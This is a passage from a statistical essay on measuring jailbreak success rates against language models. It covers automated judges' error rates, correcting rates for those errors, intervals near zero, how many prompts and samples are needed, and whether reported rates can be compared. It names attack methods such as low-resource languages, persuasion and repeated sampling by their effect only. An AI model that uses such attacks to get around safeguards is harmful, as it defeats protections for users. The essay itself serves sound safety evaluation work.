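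False negatives matter less as N grows, if they are random. A judge that catches 76% of harmful answers makes a p of 1% look like 0.76%. This lowers the measured ASR@100 from 63% to 53%, but ASR@1,000 is over 99.9% either way.

Running more attempts doesn't correct the error if the judge consistently misses one kind of answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on responses to Chinese requests transformed in 21 ways. All seven caught a smaller share of the harmful responses to two transformations that hide content in the structure of the text. Models also gave harmful responses to these two most often, in 91% and 70% of cases. Other AI models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked a sample, so the labels may contain some of the same errors as the judges' verdicts.

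### The highest score is often a mistake

Many testers, and some attack programs, keep only the response the judge scores highest. This favours responses the judge has overrated. Suppose every response to a request is equally harmless and deserves a score of 0.1, and the judge's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 1,000 scores will average about 0.42.

Using one model to pick the response and another to judge it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly compared with having the judge also pick the response. But the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably shared many errors.

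### Eight attacks under three judging procedures

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They tested eight attack methods on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests from AdvBench, and judged the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third is Qwen3-30B, which uses a rubric (written scoring instructions) to assess whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

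The table gives the average success rate over the three models:

| Kind of attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
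| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack that uses less common languages ranks first when responses are judged by keywords and last when they are judged by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help with the request.

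The rubric is sometimes the more lenient judge. The fictional scenario has a success rate of 37.3% under the rubric and 0% under the classifier. For two of the attacks on Vicuna, the rubric even counts more successes than keyword matching does, presumably because some responses contained a refusal phrase but still helped.

In a second experiment, Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests 100 times at temperature 0.8, with no attack. The success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. In the main test, with one response per request, keyword matching and the rubric had both found no successes for this model. Keyword matching could go from 0% to 100% even if few responses lacked a listed phrase. If about 4% of responses to every request lacked one, there would be an even chance of finding at least one such response for all 50 requests in 100 tries each. Some of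 the responses counted as successes were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

The hand check mentioned earlier gave a success rate of about 42%, or about four fewer successful requests than the rubric. A false-positive rate of 0.15% per response would be enough to explain the gap. But the hand check was informal and relied on one author's sense of what counts as success.

The study used only 50 requests, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. They also acknowledge gaps in how they selected responses. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted a success if any one of them lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier was given one response picked by a separate scorer, and the rubric judge's highest score was used. The records do not fully show which responses each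 judge received. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is therefore a difference between whole procedures and may not come entirely from the judges' verdicts.

Nobody has checked this rubric judge against independent human labels either. The judge model also helped run two of the attacks, including persuasion, which ranked first under the rubric.

### How often do judges agree with people?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The harder dataset contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that were not outright refusals. People labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. The first three rows of the table show error rates for three of these judges, calculated from the published scores. The fourth row covers the judge that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard, which was checked on 600 hand-labelled attempts.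 The last row covers the group of judges used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JADES | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| FAR.AI's judge | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| MLCommons group | 37.9% | 16.4% |

These rates come from different sets of responses, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. If any of these rates applied to every response, it would be too high for a test with hundreds of attempts per request. The overall rate is probably lower, because most responses from a well-guarded model are plain refusals, which are easier to judge. If 1% of responses are harmless non-refusals and the judge flags 3.9% of those and nothing else, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.04%.

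Overall accuracy hides these differences. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the 330 responses correctly, but a judge that labeled every response harmless would have been correct on 77.9%. Of the 85 responses the JailbreakBench judge flagged as harmful, 30 were harmless.

Error rates also vary by subject. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses about chemical threats but less than 3% in every other domain. It missed 11.4% of harmful answers in cyber and 33% in biology. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the team re-examined only the cases where the judge and the human label differed. This review could resolve disagreements, but it could not find cases where both were wrong.

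Some validations look much better. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three experts 98.3% of the time, on 50 responses from each type of attack. The researchers picked GPT-4o because it agreed best on this same sample, so the figure is probably slightly too high. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found 94% and 98% agreement for two judges of attacks on AI agents. All the disagreements were false positives, and flagged successes made up half of each sample, so about 12% and 4% of the flagged successes were wrong.

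*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst result. It tested four open models with plain requests and four attack methods. One judge screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They found that 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong labels, but the counts give 22%.) Even a good judge can produce a figure this low when harmful responses are rare. If 0.03% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, only about 23% of the responses it flags will be harmful.

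Four other judges then labelled a selection of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

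The title exaggerates, because the test left out every response that the first judge had not flagged, including most of the obvious refusals. If 90% of all responses are refusals that judges always recognise, and the judges guess on the rest, they are right 95% of the time. But repeated sampling collects the hard cases, where they guess. Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Three judges had an overall accuracy of 51 to 59%, but were right about only 17 to 30% of the responses that all the others had misjudged. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would have matched their overall accuracy.

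### Correcting for a known error rate

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct the measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. The flagged responses are a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

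Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. FAR.AI's judge has a sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 97.7%. If it flags 20% of responses, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.023)/0.741, or 23.9%. The next table also shows what happens if the false-positive rate is really slightly lower or higher than 2.3%:

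| Observed rate | Corrected, f = 1.5% | Corrected, f = 2.3% | Corrected, f = 3.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 24.7% | 23.9% | 23.1% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 0.9% | below zero |

The correction is stable at high rates, where it mostly adds back harmful answers that the judge missed. It becomes unreliable when the observed rate is close to the judge's false-positive rate, because the formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An observed rate of 3% could mean that p is 2% or zero.

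Correcting an observed success rate for judge error divides any error in that rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weaker judge leaves a larger error. For the MLCommons judges the divisor is 0.457, which more than doubles the error. With these judges, a system that never gives a harmful answer would have an observed success rate of 37.9%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and grades each system against a fixed reference, which works only if the judges make similar errors on both.

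A judge can produce different success rates for two systems that comply equally often, even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each comply half of the time. The judge is right about 80% of responses from each, but its sensitivity and false-positive rate are 76% and 16% for one system and 90% and 30% for the other. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%.

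For ASR@N, the judge's error rates must be calculated over all N attempts on a request, not per response. If the judge's false-positive rate per response, f, is 0.1%, it wrongly counts 63.2% of unbroken requests as broken after 1,000 attempts. If it also catches every request that did break, a measured ASR@1,000 of 70% corrects to about 18%. The corrected figure would be 33% if f were 0.08%, and almost zero if f were 0.12%. No realistic validation can determine f this precisely, since even showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless responses with no false flags.

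### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

In practice, the tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled responses, and the confidence interval should include the error in both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

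Here o is the observed rate among n responses, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful responses, and c is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses. In a hand-labelled set, it catches 76 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 9 of 400 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 1.0%, and the interval Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0 to 2.8%. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so judging another 10,000 responses would hardly narrow the interval. Their rule for dividing the hand labels would put about ten times as many on harmless responses as on harmful ones.

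*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, computes its intervals by simulation. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the papers, draws a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the hand labels, and applies the correction. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. A guardrail test could do the same but should resample whole requests rather than individual responses, because responses to the same request are not independent.

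A judge's error rates on one model's responses may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges on exam answers and found that sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Fiedler prefers a method that starts from the human rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on that sample and on the full test. Lee and colleagues object that this kind of estimate is biased when the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled sample and the test. Drawing the hand-labelled sample at random from each model's responses, separately for each attack, avoids both problems.

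A purely random sample is inefficient when harmful answers are rare, because 500 responses with a p of 1% contain only about five harmful ones. But in the example above, labelling those 500 by hand and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge beats human labels alone mainly when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near one half.

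It is usually better to use the judge's flags to choose which responses people read. In the example, people could read all 300 flagged responses and a random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged ones. If they find 80 harmful responses among the flagged and one among the unflagged, the estimated total is 80 + 9,700/500, or about 99, which is again 1.0% of the 10,000 responses. The 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 0.8% to 1.9%. Its upper end depends almost entirely on how many harmful responses the judge failed to flag, so further labels should go to the unflagged responses.

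For ASR@N, someone can read the responses the judge flagged for each request until they find a harmful one. If they find none, the request counts as unbroken. False positives then add reading time but no longer raise the success rate, unless the reader makes the same mistake as the judge.

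## How many prompts and samples does a safety claim need?

Even with a perfect judge, a measured success rate varies by chance, because it depends on which prompts the tester picked and which responses the model sampled. Most current advice on error bars for language model tests is based on two papers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger set of possible questions and derives the uncertainty from that. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that results need error bars but show that Miller's standard formula fails in small tests. The formula also fails in large tests when the true rate is close to zero, as compliance probabilities often are.

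### Intervals for a rate near zero

If n attempts are independent and a share p̂ of them yield harmful answers, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in p̂. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent results approximately follows by the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the second title).

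If the model refuses all 100 of 100 attempts, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. With a true p of 1%, this happens 37% of the time, so the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time. Three other intervals avoid the problem:

- The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. It doesn't collapse, because any p above zero has a standard error above zero.
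- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. It leaves out a value of p if a count as high as the observed one, or as low, would have a chance below 2.5%.
- The Beta-posterior interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about p before the test. With a flat prior and k harmful answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%.

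| Interval | 0 harmful answers in 100 | 2 harmful answers in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They recommend the Wilson or Beta interval, which both came close to their target, over Clopper-Pearson, which was wider than necessary.

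I would still use Clopper-Pearson for guardrails. Few of the simulated rates were close to zero, where the Wilson interval can be unreliable. With 100 attempts and a p just under 0.18%, the Wilson interval contains p only 84% of the time, because a single harmful answer pushes its lower limit above p. That error makes the model look less safe than it is, so it does not undermine a safety claim. But Clopper-Pearson contains p at least 95% of the time whatever p is, and its upper limits in the table are no higher than Wilson's.

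Bowyer and colleagues do not object to using the normal formula with thousands of questions. But even thousands can be too few when the probability of a harmful answer is near zero. With 5,000 attempts and a probability of 0.02%, the average number of harmful answers is one, and the formula gives an interval of zero width 37% of the time.

The Beta interval also needs care near zero, because a flat prior assigns a 99% probability to p being above 1% before any data are collected. After 100 refusals, the average of the updated distribution is 1.0% with the flat prior and 0.5% with the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1. These averages depend so much on the prior that they are weak evidence about the model. The upper limits of the intervals, 3.6% and 2.5%, depend on it less.

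### What a run of refusals shows

For an unbroken run of refusals, the upper limit has a simple form. A model with compliance probability p refuses n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p for which this equals 5%:

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article on medical trials. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is lower than the 3.6% in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

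Showing that p is below 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that refusals on all 520 AdvBench prompts would put the upper bound on p at 0.57%.

The rule also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose p is 1% and the tester starts again after every harmful answer, perhaps after a patch that doesn't work. Each start has a 5% chance of reaching 299 refusals in a row, so ten starts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such run. Testers who want to check the results as they come in can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, wider than those for a fixed n, that all contain p at once with 95% probability. Chang (2026) notes in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*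 that these intervals remain valid whenever the tester stops.

### More prompts or more responses?

Suppose a tester draws K prompts at random and samples m responses to each. The variance of a single outcome is, as before, Var(p) plus the average of p(1 − p). Taking m responses per prompt divides the second part by m, and averaging over K prompts divides the total by K, so the variance of the overall rate is

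[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/m] / K,

where E stands for the average over prompts. More responses reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both.

For the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 9.1%, Var(p) is 0.0153 and E(p(1 − p)) is 0.0673. With 200 prompts, the standard errors are:

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error (percentage points) |
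| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.89 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.87 |

Sampling 100 responses per prompt instead of 10 barely reduces the standard error. With 20 prompts and 100 responses each, the standard error is 2.83 points, but it falls to 0.64 points if the same 2,000 responses come from 2,000 different prompts.

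If new prompts cost nothing, one response per prompt is therefore best for estimating the average. In practice, someone has to write and check each prompt. If a new prompt costs c times as much as sampling and judging one response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is about

√(c × E(p(1 − p))/Var(p)).

Here the ratio of the two variances is 4.4, so the best m is about 7 if a prompt costs as much as 10 responses, and about 21 if it costs as much as 100.

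Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on estimates of each source of variance. That plan added questions until none were left, then added new wordings of the instructions. Where judges disagree, some of the calls should go to more judges.

Forecasting ASR@N takes dozens of responses per prompt, because the forecast depends on how p varies between prompts. But those extra responses add little to the precision of the average.

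Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, suggest giving more repeats to the items whose scores vary most. Their method, developed for judges' scores, reduced the largest error for the same budget. A crude version would be dangerous for testing guardrails, because a prompt refused five times out of five has a measured variance of zero. The tester would stop sampling it, although its p could easily be 10%.

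Lowering the temperature is not a good way to save samples either. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature zero turns every p above one half into 1 and every other p into 0. The variation between responses to the same prompt disappears, but Var(p) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. For a guardrail, the average would also change. If most prompts have a p below one half, the model always refuses most of them at temperature zero.

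### When the benchmark is the whole population

The floor of 0.87 points exists because the 200 prompts are a sample from a larger population. If the tester cares only about those 200 prompts, the Var(p) term disappears and the variance of the estimate is E(p(1 − p))/(mK). The standard error is then 1.83 points with one response per prompt, 0.58 with ten and 0.18 with 100, and it continues to fall toward zero as the tester samples more responses.

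Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST, the US standards institute where they work, notes in its announcement, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though more trials per question can narrow the interval.

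In an intermediate case, the tester draws K prompts from a benchmark of K₀ and wants the average for the whole benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-prompt part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − K/K₀. Using 100 of 400 prompts reduces that part by a quarter, and using all 400 removes it.

The choice of target matters even more when the model never complies. Suppose a model refuses all 100 attempts at each of 200 prompts. If the target is those 200 prompts, all 20,000 responses count, and the 95% upper bound on the average p is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. If the target is the population the prompts came from, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, however many responses the tester samples per prompt. If the model always complied with 1.5% of possible requests, a random set of 200 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

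A statement about a named benchmark can use the smaller figure, but one about requests for help with chemical weapons, for example, needs the larger one. Even the larger figure assumes that the prompts were drawn at random, which benchmark designers don't do. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, but no confidence interval accounts for this kind of mismatch.

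### Prompts that come in families

The variance formula is for K independent prompts, but many test sets contain groups of related ones, such as rewordings of one request or many requests placed in the same attack template. If one prompt in a group succeeds, the others probably will too, so each adds less information than an unrelated prompt.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

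1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. Repeated responses to one prompt are also a group. In the Beta example, ρ is 0.185, so with ten responses per prompt the design effect is 2.67, and 2,000 responses are worth 750 independent ones. A tester who treats all 2,000 as independent gets a standard error of 0.64 points instead of 1.05.

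Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the overall average from every result, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The tester then sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of results. If results in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the totals are large and so is the standard error. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary standard error.

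The bootstrap is a more flexible alternative because it works for ASR@N or any other summary. It draws K prompts at random from a test set of K prompts, with repeats allowed, keeps all the responses to each, and recalculates the success rate. Repeating these steps thousands of times gives a set of rates, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. The bootstrap must resample whole prompts, or whole families of prompts, rather than single responses.

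The bootstrap fails near zero for the same reason as the normal formula. If no prompt yielded a harmful answer, none will in any resample. If one of 200 prompts did, with one response per prompt, the bootstrap's upper limit is about 1.5%, compared with 2.8% for Clopper-Pearson. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals miss the true value too often in small tests.

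In their simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups reached its target in small tests. But it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data, an advantage it would not have with real results. When they used true rates that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested these methods on real results from maths and programming tasks. One experiment drew 100 maths problems from different numbers of templates:

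| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about the same width even though the true spread more than tripled. Resampling templates helped, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. In the programming test, where the groups were software projects, coverage fell to 53% with two projects and to zero with one.

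Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from earlier results or a pilot test and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for the average score on the maths problems. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, however, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. That measure is the counterpart of ASR@16, so an interval for ASR@N from a few families of prompts is probably too narrow even after this correction.

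### Comparing two models

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than putting a bound on either. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of independent trials per model is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 trials per model. Halving both rates roughly doubles the number, to about 4,700 for 1% against 0.5%, and telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000.

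Public benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has 22.6% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, so it would miss the improvement about three times out of four. A one-sided test for a rise from 0.5% to 1% would miss it just as often, and a two-sided test would miss either change more often. "No significant difference" from the previous model is therefore weak evidence that safety has not worsened.

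Giving both models the same prompts can help. The tester calculates the difference in success rate for each prompt and the standard error of those differences, so that a prompt that is easy for both models cancels out. Suppose that both models follow the Beta distribution above and that their compliance probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. With 200 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference in percentage points is:

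| Responses per prompt | Different prompts | Same prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.61 |

With one response per prompt, pairing hardly helps, because most of the noise comes from sampling the responses and doesn't cancel. Repeated responses therefore help more in a paired comparison than in a test of a single model.

Miller's example understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling noise. Miller says pairing reduces the variance by a third in this case, but these figures imply a reduction of one half. Detecting a three-point difference would then take about 730 questions, not the 969 on which Miller bases the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000.

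When comparing success rates of 2% and 1%, pairing could at best reduce the 2,300 trials per model to about 780. That would require every prompt that broke the safer model to also break the other, which is unlikely when each success depends largely on chance.

### Several categories of harm

Safety tests often report results for each category of harm. If a tester compares two equally safe models in 12 categories and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of categories. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate then takes about 4,050 trials per model in each category, or nearly 49,000 per model across all 12.

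Clean results need a similar correction. Colombi and colleagues give the bound for M categories as log(M/0.05)/n, where n is the number of attempts in each. With 12 categories this is about 5.5/n, instead of 3/n for a single category, so a claim that p is below 1% in every clean category needs about 550 attempts per category.

Although the bound applies only to categories that came out clean, Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting for only those categories, because the results determine which ones they are. Suppose there are 100 categories with 1,000 attempts each, and p is 0.4% in all of them. About two categories will come out clean by luck. More than half the time, exactly one or two will, and correcting for only those gives a bound of 0.30% or 0.37%, both below the true value.

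### How far can a clean result change a belief?

Kaur approaches sample size through the evidence that a result provides. Suppose a model's harm rate is either an elevated p or an acceptable rp, where r is below 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of n refusals at the elevated rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the rate is elevated equal the earlier odds times this ratio. The evidential ceiling is Kaur's term for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget.

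With p = 1% and r = 0.5, 138 clean attempts halve the odds that the rate is elevated, and 458 divide them by ten. A third standard is that a model with a 1% rate must have less than a 5% chance of passing, which takes 299 attempts. This is the rule of three again, and it doesn't take the acceptable rate into account. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with a 1% rate, so passing divides the odds by only about 4.5.

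The numbers grow in proportion to 1/p. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that a tester could afford. Halving the odds with that budget requires p to be at least

0.693/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 72,000, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For rarer harms, even 100,000 clean attempts don't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms. For some of them, importance sampling is an option.

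A single failure doesn't always count against a model in this framework. Kaur reports that when the elevated harm rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable rate over the elevated one. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing only one divides the odds that the model has the elevated rate by about seven, and seeing none divides them by about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, one harmful answer raises those odds by about 54%.

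The thresholds depend on the contrast r, which Kaur sets at 0.5 because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. Other values give quite different results:

| Acceptable rate as a share of the elevated rate | Clean attempts to halve the odds at p = 1% | Clean attempts to divide them by ten | Lowest p at which 100,000 attempts halve the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 69 | 230 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
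| 10% | 77 | 255 | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 138 | 458 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 687 | 2,281 | 6.9 in 100,000 |

A wider contrast lowers the floor by at most half, while a narrower one can raise it without limit. So the floor is fairly robust when comparing p with a much lower rate. It doesn't rule out a useful upper bound, since 100,000 clean attempts still put p below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 are enough if the highest tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000.

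The independence assumption is more likely to fail. Differences in p between prompts don't invalidate the calculation if each attempt uses a new, randomly drawn prompt. But suppose the tester makes 300 attempts by sampling ten responses to each of 30 prompts. If every prompt has p = 1%, the chance of a clean result is 4.9%. If the model always complies with 1% of prompts and never with the rest, the chance is 74%, because repeating a prompt adds no information. Kaur acknowledges that related prompts weaken a clean result and suggests the design effect as a rough correction. A judge that misses 24% of harmful answers also raises the required number of attempts from 299 to 393.

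The attempts in an adaptive attack are not independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same at an elevated failure rate of one in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To measure them, testers would have to run the campaign against models already known to be unsafe and others already known to be acceptably safe.

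## What must a report state for success rates to be comparable?

Even when testers use enough prompts and samples to measure success rates precisely, two rates may measure different things. One might be the share of requests that a model answers on the first attempt, and the other the share that it answers at least once in 400 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of models and attacks fail for this reason.

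### When two rates can be compared

They compare this to a medical trial in which 40% of patients on an old treatment survive for three years and 65% of patients on a new one survive for two. Because the survival periods differ, these figures don't show that the new treatment is better, even if the trial had a million patients.

An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid estimate of its own probability (measurement validity).

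Giving two systems the same test doesn't guarantee that their success rates are comparable. If a developer trains a new model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it measured on the old model. Identical tests aren't always necessary either, since comparing safety in English and French requires different prompts for each language.

### Unequal attempts

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that sampling under many decoding settings got harmful answers from Llama 2 13B on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a gradient-based attack. But the sampling method had 392 tries at each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge. The gradient-based attack had one response per request, at the end of a 500-step search. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try yields at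 least one 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the gradient-based attack 392 responses too, taken from different steps of its search.

Plain requests should get as many attempts as the attacks. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but tried the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack succeeded on 88% of requests, while 31% succeeded when asked plainly. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times at temperature 2, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, and some of the responses counted as successes may have been incoherent at such a high temperature, so the 83% is only roughly comparable with the 88%. Still, most of the best attack's apparent advantage could come from the extra tries.

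Success rates can also differ in how they combine several attacks. Suppose each of ten prompt templates works on a different tenth of the requests. An attacker who can try all ten on every request succeeds on 100% of them, while one who must use the same template for every request succeeds on 10%. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of rate.

### Unsuitable requests and uneven judges

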